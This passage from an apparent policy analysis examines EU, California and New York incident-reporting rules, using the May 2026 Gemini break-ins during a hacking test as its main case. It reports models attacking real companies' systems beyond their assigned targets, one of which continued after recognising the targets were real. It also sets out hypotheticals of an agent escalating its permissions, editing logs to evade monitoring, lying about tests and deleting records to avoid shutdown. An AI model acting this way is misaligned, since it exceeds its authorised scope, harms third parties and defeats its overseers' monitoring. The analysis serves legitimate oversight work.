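OpenAI and Anthropic faced more specific questions. Both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin recounts from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for further details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

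A complete set of incident reports would have answered most of these questions. The Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been, which suggests that it did not trust the reports it had received to cover every incident. Nothing in the coverage indicates that the Commission put the same questions to Google.

### Enforcement so far

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that if a company's answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act or request corrective measures under Article 93. In serious cases it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, was wrong about the office's formal powers when he told MLex that it cannot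 restrict models from the European market, but he is right that withdrawing a model may achieve little if it remains available online.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties and for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, as Lawfare explains. A company that didn't report an event might argue that the definition of a serious incident is unclear, but it couldn't use that excuse for omitting the event when the AI Office asked about it directly.

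Wilson Sonsini notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period, so the duties may not yet apply to an incident with an older model. The Gemini 3 family came out later, so the transitional period does not cover it.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information and had not announced a fine over an unreported incident. An open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would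 let officials see some incidents for themselves. Neither Article 55 nor the definition of a serious incident appears to have changed since the break-ins.

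## The Gemini break-ins of May 2026

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models for security risks. Google learned of the break-ins in late July and confirmed them on 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. SB 53 almost certainly did not require Google to report the break-ins to California. The EU's rules may have required Google to report them, depending on facts that Google has not made public, including which Gemini model was in the test.

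### What Gemini did

The exercise was a "capture the flag" test, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve hidden information. Gemini's target was a fictional company that turned out to share its name with a real one. Irregular had meant to keep the model offline but left internet access open by mistake, according to Sabin's *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026), which draws on the Journal's report. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's protected system. It entered the other two with login details it had found in a public repository.

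Press accounts disagree about whether this was an escape. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, writes that Gemini "bypassed testing safeguards" to reach the internet. Irregular says the connection was open, which is more convincing because two of its other customers describe the same fault. OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfiguration and said it involved no sophisticated sandbox escape. Anthropic likewise writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models went online "via an open path".

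It is less clear how Gemini chose its targets. Kitson describes three fictional companies that shared names with real ones, while Sabin describes only one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a blog post of 14 August, traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", which supports Sabin's account. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, so Irregular's description may be too simple. If only one name clashed, mistaken identity explains only one of the three break-ins, and Gemini must have strayed further from its assigned target in the other two.

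Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that in all three cases the model stopped when it realised it had entered real companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information. Google has named neither the companies nor the model, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

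### From discovery to disclosure

The break-ins came to light because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. By 24 July it had found three, all in tests involving Irregular, and it told the firm on 27 July. Irregular says it notified "all relevant labs" in late July, and Google was one of them.

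Adkins said that Google then made sure the three companies knew, and that it worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Sabin reports that her team contacted the companies. Neither account gives a date, and the statements quoted in the press do not mention Cal OES or the AI Office. No report to either authority is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none was filed, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out, and the AI Office also keeps them confidential.

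Google took about seven weeks from Irregular's notice to tell the public, much longer than its competitors. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, six days after it had found its incidents. OpenAI published on 4 August, six days after Irregular had notified it. Meta confirmed its case that same week, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, at about the time the news site The Information reported it. Google issued a short statement, whereas Anthropic named two of its three models, described the third as an internal research model, and explained what each had done.

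For much of that time, outsiders had good reason to think that only three laboratories were involved. In early August, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether any other client had been affected. In its post of 14 August, Irregular said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment for another five weeks. Irregular may have thought Google's case too minor for Google to count as "relevant", but it later told Axios that the case involved the same security issues as the others.

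### Google's reasons and the criticism

Google told the Journal that the break-ins did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected its mistake. Senjo M R (2026) reports in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* that Google compared this to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Adkins said "the model acted appropriately".

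The comparison with a bug bounty is weak. Companies that run bug bounties invite people to look for flaws and set rules for the search, and Google has not said that any of the three companies had invited anyone. Researchers who find a flaw are also expected to report it promptly. If the companies learned of the break-ins only after Irregular's notice, at least eight weeks passed before they heard. The login details that Gemini used for two of the break-ins were in a public repository, where a criminal could also have found them. An earlier warning would have let the companies change those details.

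Google has a better argument about the model's behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on each time. If Google's account is right, Gemini behaved better, although it stopped only after it had broken in. Another Anthropic model also stopped by itself, but Anthropic still judged that it had gone "further before stopping than we would want". Anthropic also said it was discussing with METR an outside review that would include access to all the transcripts. Nobody outside Google and Irregular appears to have checked when and why Gemini stopped.

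TechSpot objected that Google "kept it quiet for months". This is slightly unfair, since Google seems to have known for about seven weeks, but waiting had little benefit. Google could have described the fault without naming the companies, as Anthropic did. The fault was public knowledge by August, so a short statement would not have helped an attacker.

Kerns blames the incident on human error, because it might not have happened if Irregular had set up the test correctly. Irregular accepts there was an oversight but argues that it was hard to detect. Its tests involve thousands of simulations, usually completed within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are full of intended attacks, so an attack on a real company does not stand out. Irregular also says that internet access is sometimes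 necessary, since real attackers have it. The laboratories may share some of the blame, because a source told Axios that they and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

Security experts were unimpressed by this explanation, which Irregular published before outsiders knew about the Gemini break-ins. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec, who said that monitoring such tests "is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Anthropic's experience supports Elze. It found the six relevant runs among 141,006 within about a day of starting to look, so logs of this kind are evidently searchable, at least for someone who knows what to look for.

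Irregular wrote that the laboratories' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same underlying cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. He is right, and the distinction matters because the laws place the duty to report on each developer. If these break-ins had been reportable, Anthropic's disclosure would not have excused Google from filing its own report. The EU's Code allows a company to cover several similar incidents in one report, but it does not provide for one company to report on behalf of another.

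### The California and New York laws

SB 53 was in force in May. The table compares the known facts with its four grounds for reporting.

| Ground in SB 53 | Known facts | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their theft, causing injury | No sign that anyone obtained Gemini's weights, and no reported injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No reported damage | No |
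| Loss of control causing injury | Gemini attacked systems outside the test, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No sign of deception | Almost certainly not |

The break-ins don't qualify under the first three rows, which require harm, because none occurred. That requirement is partly the result of the legislature's amendments, which narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

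Unpublished facts could matter only on the question of deception. Gemini apparently mistook the websites for part of the test, and a model can use an open connection without deceiving anyone. The scenario that Irregular described in August did ask models to try to avoid detection. If Gemini received the same instructions and hid its activity, it was trying to fool the fictional company's defenders, as the test required. The transcripts would change the answer only if they showed that Gemini had hidden its internet access from the people supervising it. Even then, Google could argue that Gemini had deceived Irregular rather than the developer, and that guessing a password is weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

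New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, so it would not have required a report either if it had been in force. Its shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference.

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act is harder to apply. It covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", and the control that should have kept Gemini offline had failed without anyone noticing. The break-ins might also count as autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Irregular writes that models attacked the real website "despite receiving no such instructions", although Irregular had told them to attack a target.

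Google would have had to report only if the incident also gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Irregular argues that its incidents revealed nothing notable about any model, because the website lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. Google could add that Gemini stopped by itself. A regulator might answer that the ease of the attacks is itself worrying, and point out that models from four laboratories had attacked strangers' systems without the firm running the tests noticing.

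On balance, Google could have defended a decision not to report under the June bill, because the techniques were basic and no harm followed. It would still have had to decide quickly. If Irregular's notice contained the main facts, the bill's 72-hour reporting period would have ended by about 3 August.

### The EU's rules

Under the AI Act's definition, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the listed kinds of harm. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or disruption to infrastructure, and a model that enters a system and leaves has probably not done serious damage to property. That leaves a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights, including the right to data protection. EU law can treat unauthorised access to personal data as a breach even if nobody copies the data, so what Gemini could access matters even though it reportedly took nothing. Google would have had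 to consider this ground seriously if the systems held customer records from the EU, but the definition was probably not met if they held only software or test data.

The Code's separate category, "serious cybersecurity breach", fits the break-ins better because it includes cyberattacks. Gemini entered three companies' systems without permission, and most people would call that a cyberattack. Google could argue that the breach was not serious, since the model stopped and the companies suffered no damage. It could also argue, less convincingly, that the category only shortens the deadline for incidents that already meet the Act's definition.

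Google's other possible defence is the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market, so it matters which model was involved. Sabin describes the test as part of routine pre-deployment testing, which suggests an unreleased Gemini. But Irregular says such tests generally include both the model intended for release and a baseline model for comparison. The baseline might well be an older version that customers already use. CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests included non-public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but those companies' incidents also involved released models, so the other cases do not show whether the Gemini model responsible had been released.

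Google could hardly rely on the exemption if the model was one of the Gemini 3 family already on the EU market. If the model was unreleased, Google could argue, as lawyers have for OpenAI, that the Act does not yet apply to it, but that argument is disputed.

The location of the three companies could also matter, but Google has not disclosed it. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents affected the EU.

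Google therefore had a reasonable case for not reporting, but a much weaker one than in California. It also had limited knowledge of the consequences, because the affected systems belonged to other companies. A short confidential report to the AI Office would have been safer.

The May date of the break-ins would not necessarily have protected Google from a fine, even though the AI Office gained its power to fine only on 2 August. The Code's five days run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If Irregular told Google between 27 and 31 July, the deadline fell between 1 and 5 August, so Google could have missed it after the AI Office was able to impose fines.

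### Google DeepMind's disclosure clause

Google DeepMind's framework probably did not call for a notice to any government either. Its disclosure clause applies only to a model that has reached a CCL and the company considers an unmitigated, material risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model in the test had reached the cyber CCL without knowing which model it was. The break-ins are poor evidence because guessing passwords and using leaked login details are basic techniques that a model far below the CCL could manage, and a model above it would also use them if they worked.

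Even for a model at the CCL, Google could have concluded that no unmitigated risk remained, because the clause covers the risk a model poses from now on, not what it has already done. Irregular says it had fixed the fault before the first public disclosure on 30 July, so the danger may have ended within days of Google learning about it. Google DeepMind could still have used the framework's option of telling other organisations about the incident so that they could learn from it. Irregular had already warned the other laboratories, but the many companies that build and run their own hacking tests could also have benefited from a warning.

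### When an outside tester holds the evidence

Irregular notified Google between eight and 13 weeks after the break-ins. Even if the incident had been reportable, no reporting deadline would have started for Google before then, because each deadline depends on what the developer itself knows. The duty to report did not apply to Irregular, which was neither Gemini's developer nor its provider.

Irregular does not seem to have withheld anything during those weeks. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. The evidence was presumably in the logs of the May test, but nobody had recognised it. Unread logs probably do not start any of these deadlines, since "discovering" and "learning" both require knowledge. This gives developers little legal reason to read their testers' logs promptly. Google has not said whether it had its own copies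 of the transcripts. If it did, it could have found the break-ins the same way Anthropic found its own.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is an example of a tester that did know first. According to OpenAI, the institute began a test on 25 July in which models from two laboratories went beyond the permitted targets. The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. On 3 August it told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events. The institute found no harm, and nothing suggests that this was a reportable incident. But if it had been a serious breach under the Code, a five-day deadline counted from the institute's detection would have fallen on 2 August, the day before OpenAI was told. Counted from when OpenAI learned of the activity, the deadline would have been 8 August.

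It would be unfair to penalise a developer for missing a deadline it could not have known about, but the present rules also let a tester take weeks to pass on what it knows without either company breaking the law. A regulator could argue that a tester hired by Google acts on Google's behalf, so Google counts as knowing whatever the tester knows. None of these laws addresses the point, and a developer would certainly contest it.

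Irregular could have reported to California directly, since an analysis by the California Legislature confirms that members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. But it had little reason to, because the laboratories are its customers, and it held back even its own public account out of respect for their "respective processes". An individual engineer at the firm would have taken a personal risk by reporting. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at companies like Google whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025), but the legislature removed contractors from those protections before passing the bill.

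Developers could close much of this gap through contracts, without a change in the law. They could require testers to report any contact with a real system within 24 hours and include the transcripts. After its own incidents, OpenAI promised to review its outside testing and set up clearer procedures for notification and escalation. Irregular has called for the parties to agree before a test begins on rules for sharing transcripts. Adkins mentioned changes to Irregular's testing processes but did not say whether the firm must now tell Google about an incident within a fixed time.

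## Which other Gemini events would have to be reported

Google would not have to report most of the events in the table below to California or New York, but it would have to report several to the EU's AI Office. The table is for a model large enough to fall under every law, after New York's law has taken effect. The two states share a column because they use the same definition, as Illinois does. Google would have 15 days to report a qualifying event in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

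| Event | Basis | California and New York | EU | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Gemini's weights, with no injury | Hypothetical | No | Probably, within 5 days | Disclosure clause applies only if the model is at a CCL |
| Gemini deceives Google's monitoring during ordinary internal use | Hypothetical | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, unless harm follows | New risk assessment, but probably no disclosure |
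| Gemini does the same in a test built to elicit it | Hypothetical | No | No | New risk assessment, but probably no disclosure |
| Criminals or state hackers use Gemini | Documented | Not in the known cases | Only if a serious breach or other listed harm follows | May lead to stronger safeguards |
| A user dies after conversations with Gemini | Alleged in a lawsuit | No | Within 10 days, if a link is reasonably likely and the EU's rules apply | Largely outside its scope |
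| A Gemini agent damages a customer's systems | Hypothetical | Only with an injury or catastrophic harm | Within 15 days if the damage is serious, or 2 for critical infrastructure | Usually outside its scope |
| An evaluation shows that a model has reached a CCL | Hypothetical | No | No | Safety case, and disclosure if the risk is unmitigated and material |

### Stolen weights

If an employee copied a Gemini model's weights and sold them, neither California nor New York would require a report until the theft resulted in death or bodily injury. If the buyer used the copy to attack a hospital and a patient was hurt, the theft would become reportable. But Google would first have to find out that the attackers were using its model, and its logs would not show this because the stolen copy would run on someone else's computers.

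The AI Office would probably expect a report within five days, because the Code gives theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Google could argue that copying weights causes none of the harms listed in the Act, but that would be awkward for a company whose weights are among its most valuable property.

The framework's disclosure clause fits this event unusually well if the stolen model has reached a CCL. Google normally relies on safeguards to keep the risk from such a model acceptable, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove those safeguards. Google would therefore find it hard to describe the risk as mitigated. The clause would not apply to a model below every CCL.

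The closest documented cases are attempts to imitate Gemini without taking its weights. TechInformed describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, which could help someone train another model to copy its abilities. This technique, known as model extraction or distillation, uses ordinary access to the model and violates Google's terms of service. It doesn't give anyone the weights, so it falls outside the state definitions even if someone is later hurt. Google (2026) wrote in February that it had often seen private companies attempt this, but had not seen advanced persistent threats (hacking groups, many of them state-backed) attack frontier models directly.

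### Deception and dangerous test results

The states' deception ground could apply to an incident inside Google. Suppose engineers use a Gemini agent to maintain the company's security software, and the agent gives itself extra permissions, then edits its activity logs to avoid detection by the monitoring system. The agent has deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and did so during ordinary work. Google would still have to decide whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. It would be hard to conclude that it didn't, since Google's framework lists building security infrastructure among the internal uses that could enable severe harm. Google should report the incident and state that it involved internal use.

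If the agent falsely told a Google engineer that it had run tests, the lie would not qualify, because its purpose would not be to subvert Google's controls or monitoring.

Neither California nor New York would require a report if researchers built a mock monitoring system, gave the agent a reason to evade it, and watched it edit the logs in the same way. Google might learn nearly as much about the model from this test as from the real case, but there is good reason to exclude it, because a company that had to report every successful test of this kind might run fewer tests or make them easier. Both states could still learn of the result from the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send them every three months, if Google used the test in its assessment.

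In the EU, neither version is a serious incident unless it leads to harm. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) points out that the AI Act never uses the word "misalignment". He also reports that OpenAI admitted in September that developers had no agreed way to disclose misaligned behaviour. Deception that harms no one is one of the clearest examples of something that would alarm safety researchers but that Google could lawfully keep from the AI Office, at least at first.

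Under the framework, either version would be evidence that the model had reached the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. If Google DeepMind then found the risk from internal use unacceptable, it would add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk uses. The disclosure clause would apply only if the model had also reached a CCL.

An evaluation can show that a model has reached a CCL without anything having gone wrong. If testers found an unreleased Gemini model helpful enough in high-impact cyberattacks to meet the cyber CCL, none of the incident-reporting duties would apply. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act*, by the law firm Wiley, both New York and California require a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments before it deploys a new frontier model. But Google could keep the result from the public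 for as long as it delayed the release.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL, which may give it some warning that a model is approaching that level. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold. The framework does not require Google to tell a government at this stage.

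Once a model has reached the CCL, disclosure depends on whether Google considers the risk unmitigated and material. When judging the risk of a release, Google may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. That comparison is reasonable for a release decision, since holding back one of two equally dangerous models may prevent little harm, but it is a poor reason not to inform a government, which would want to know that a second company had reached that level.

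### Attackers who use Gemini

People already use Gemini to prepare and carry out cyberattacks. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May by Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that tracks hackers, describes several cases. A group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and used it to look for flaws in devices such as TP-Link routers. APT27, a group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up its work on software that probably manages a network for hiding where attacks come from.

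PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, uses Gemini during attacks. It sends a description of the victim's screen to the model gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which returns an action and screen coordinates. The program then simulates the tap or swipe. It can also capture the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it to get back into the phone. Google disabled the assets associated with the attackers.

These cases do not appear to meet the state definitions. Nobody had obtained Gemini's weights, and the model was following its users' instructions, so Google had not obviously lost control of it. The report describes no injuries or catastrophic damage. PROMPTSPY comes closest to autonomous conduct because the model chooses each action, but gemini-2.5-flash-lite is a small model and may be below the states' compute threshold.

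A much worse attack could also fall outside the state laws if a person directed it. Suppose a criminal uses Gemini to write malicious code and personally directs an attack on several hospitals, killing 60 patients. The death toll is high enough for a catastrophic risk, but the definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Expert-level help counts only for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, although the framework's cyber CCL covers this kind of help to human attackers. If the criminal had left Gemini to run the attack unsupervised, Google would have to report it.

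Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that carries out attacks without human supervision. It compares widely used software before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update fixes, then writes code to exploit that flaw and launches the attack. Stolen data on the hackers' server indicated that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto reports that the system used both frontier models and locally hosted models, but does not name them.

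If one of them had been a Gemini model, Google might have had to report the attack to the AI Office within five days of learning of its model's involvement. California and New York would still have required a report only if the attack had caused an injury or catastrophic damage. The EU's broader category would also cover a break-in directed by a human, if the breach was serious and Gemini had contributed to it, even indirectly. Using Gemini to study a router's software would not count by itself. PROMPTSPY is a less clear case. Malware that takes over a phone in the EU could breach data-protection rules, but the EU's duties for models with systemic risk may not apply to the small model it used.

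Identifying which model an attacker used can be difficult. In the May report, Google's analysts had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication. The clues included the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. Google did not believe that Gemini was involved. Because such clues suggest only that some AI model was used, Google would usually need more specific evidence to link an attack to Gemini, such as account logs or a Gemini access key inside the malware. Its EU reporting period may not start until it has that evidence.

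The public currently learns more about hackers' use of Gemini from Google's own publications than from the state reporting laws. Google's publications include technical details that other companies can use to defend themselves, whereas the states require only a short description and keep it confidential. But Google chooses which cases to publish and when.

### Deaths and damage outside the framework

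In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google for wrongful death. The father alleges that Gemini guided Gavalas on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026), and that this was part of an escalating series of delusions that ended in his son's suicide. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

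A second lawsuit concerns a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina. Her parents allege that Gemini, on her school-issued laptop, drew her into an obsession and "coached" her suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) also covered the case in November.

Even if the allegations about Gavalas are true, his death probably isn't a critical safety incident. It is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm, so only the loss-of-control ground could apply. His family could argue that Google has lost control of a chatbot if it encourages suicide when it was designed not to. But on that reading, almost any safeguard failure that led to an injury would count as loss of control, and the legislators seem to have meant something narrower.

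The EU's definition fits such a death much better because it includes deaths that a model causes indirectly. If Gavalas had lived in the EU, Google would have had to report his death within 10 days of learning of Gemini's involvement if it considered a causal link reasonably likely. The hotline referrals would help Google dispute blame, but they would not settle whether the conversations had contributed to the death. Google would need to read the conversations promptly, and it would be hard to dismiss a detailed complaint from the family as uninformative. It is doubtful that the EU duty applies, because Gavalas died in Florida. The Act's definition of a serious incident sets no geographical limit, but the AI Office's questions to other developers have focused on effects in the EU.

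Such a death could therefore require a report to the AI Office even if it falls outside the framework. The framework's CCL for harmful manipulation covers models able to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially", resulting in harm at severe scale. A single death does not show that a model has this ability. Google DeepMind leaves other risks to Google's wider responsibility practices. The staff who handle complaints about self-harm may therefore work separately from those who watch for catastrophic risks, and both groups need to know the EU deadlines.

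Suppose a Spanish logistics company uses an agent built on Gemini, and the agent wrongly deletes the company's shipping records and backups, at a cost of €40 million. Unlike the May 2026 break-ins, this would involve a customer's own systems and real damage. The state laws would not cover the deletion, since nobody was injured and the loss is far below $1 billion. In the EU, it could well count as serious harm to property, which Google would have to report within 15 days. If the customer ran a power grid and the agent caused serious and irreversible disruption, the deadline would be two days.

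The framework would add little if the agent had deleted the records by mistake. If it had deleted them to stop its operators from shutting it down, that would raise the question of misalignment, which the framework covers. Google might need the full logs to determine why the agent deleted the records, but it would not need to do so before reporting the damage to the AI Office.

Google may also depend on the customer to tell it what happened. The AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to inform the system's provider immediately of a serious incident. Hennis notes that for systems in the Annex III categories, this duty applies only from 2 December 2027. Even then, the provider of the finished system may be a software company that built it on Gemini, and Google would learn of the incident only if that company told it. Google could address this by requiring prompt notice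 in its contracts.

A company can face legal action over an incident it had no duty to report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public through the Hugging Face attack, which Cal OES had found to be below the reporting threshold. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left their test environment.

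### A hospital incident on 1 March 2027

In this hypothetical case, Google's staff in California learn at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 that a Gemini agent has escaped its operator's control. It has disrupted a Dublin hospital's computer network and injured a patient, and more patients are at risk. The agent runs on a released Gemini model that is also available in New York and is large enough for all the laws to apply.

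Because the hospital is in Dublin, the California, New York and EU duties would all apply. The state laws do not require the injury to happen in the United States, but it is doubtful that the EU duty would apply if the hospital were in Los Angeles.

The incident meets the states' definition because a loss of control has caused bodily injury. The definition does not specify whose control matters, so Google would be unwise to delay a report on the grounds that only the operator lost control, since Google could still cut off the agent's access to the model.

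The deadlines below use Pacific time and count each day as 24 hours from 09:00 on Monday, which is the cautious method. Where the rules count calendar days, Google may have until the end of the final day. The last two dates assume Google files its first EU report on 3 March and resolves the incident on 16 April.

| Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Irish police or another suitable public safety authority | No fixed list; should cover the danger, the affected systems and how to stop the agent |
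| Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | AI Office, and Irish authorities where appropriate | Known dates, harm and people affected, chain of events, model, available evidence, response and any recommendations |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | New York's DFS office | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management agency | The same short report |
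| Tuesday 16 March, 09:00 | Cal OES | The same four items as in New York |
| Wednesday 31 March, 09:00 | AI Office | Updated report |
| Tuesday 15 June, end of day | AI Office | Final report, including the root cause |

The first notice satisfies the 24-hour emergency rule in all three states. California's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires notice to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". For a hospital in Dublin, this suggests an Irish authority, though the American laws do not name one. Google should call the hospital and the police as soon as it learns of the danger, because patients could be hurt long before the 24-hour deadline.

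The two-day EU deadline applies if the disruption to the hospital is serious and irreversible. Nobody is likely to know on Monday morning whether it is, so Google should prepare to meet that deadline. If the event is only a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is Saturday 6 March. For the injury alone it is 16 March, and if the patient dies it is Thursday 11 March, counted from when Google learned of its model's involvement. A report on 3 March would meet all these deadlines, and Google could add later developments in its updates.

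The emergency notice should not delay the reports to the states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets the New York law as requiring a report to the DFS office within 72 hours even if the developer has already told the police. Google could send the same text to Illinois and California on 4 March, though California's deadline is 12 days later. Google would gain little by waiting, since California does not require an explanation of the cause.

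Google's internal review must make its first decisions well before these deadlines. Safety staff, working with the hospital, can judge on Monday whether patients are in imminent danger, without waiting for a legal classification. Google should decide to file the EU report by Tuesday evening in California. The report is due on Wednesday at 17:00 in Dublin, which is 09:00 in California, so staff at Google Ireland Limited, the model's legal provider, could finish it during their working day. The company should settle the state classification by Wednesday evening. A review committee that met only on Fridays would first discuss the incident on 5 March, after every initial deadline except California's.

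The investigation of the cause can continue after these decisions, until the final report to the AI Office is due on 15 June.

The order could change if Google learned the facts in stages. Suppose it knew only about the agent and the disruption on Monday, and learned of the injury at 15:00 on Wednesday. The states' deadlines would then start on Wednesday, so the emergency notice would be due at 15:00 on Thursday 4 March, the New York and Illinois reports at 15:00 on Saturday 6 March, and California's on Thursday 18 March. The EU's two days would still run from Monday and would end at 09:00 on Wednesday, six hours before Google learned of the injury.

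The framework adds no deadline to this timetable. Even if its disclosure clause applied, Google could choose when to share information and which governments to share it with.
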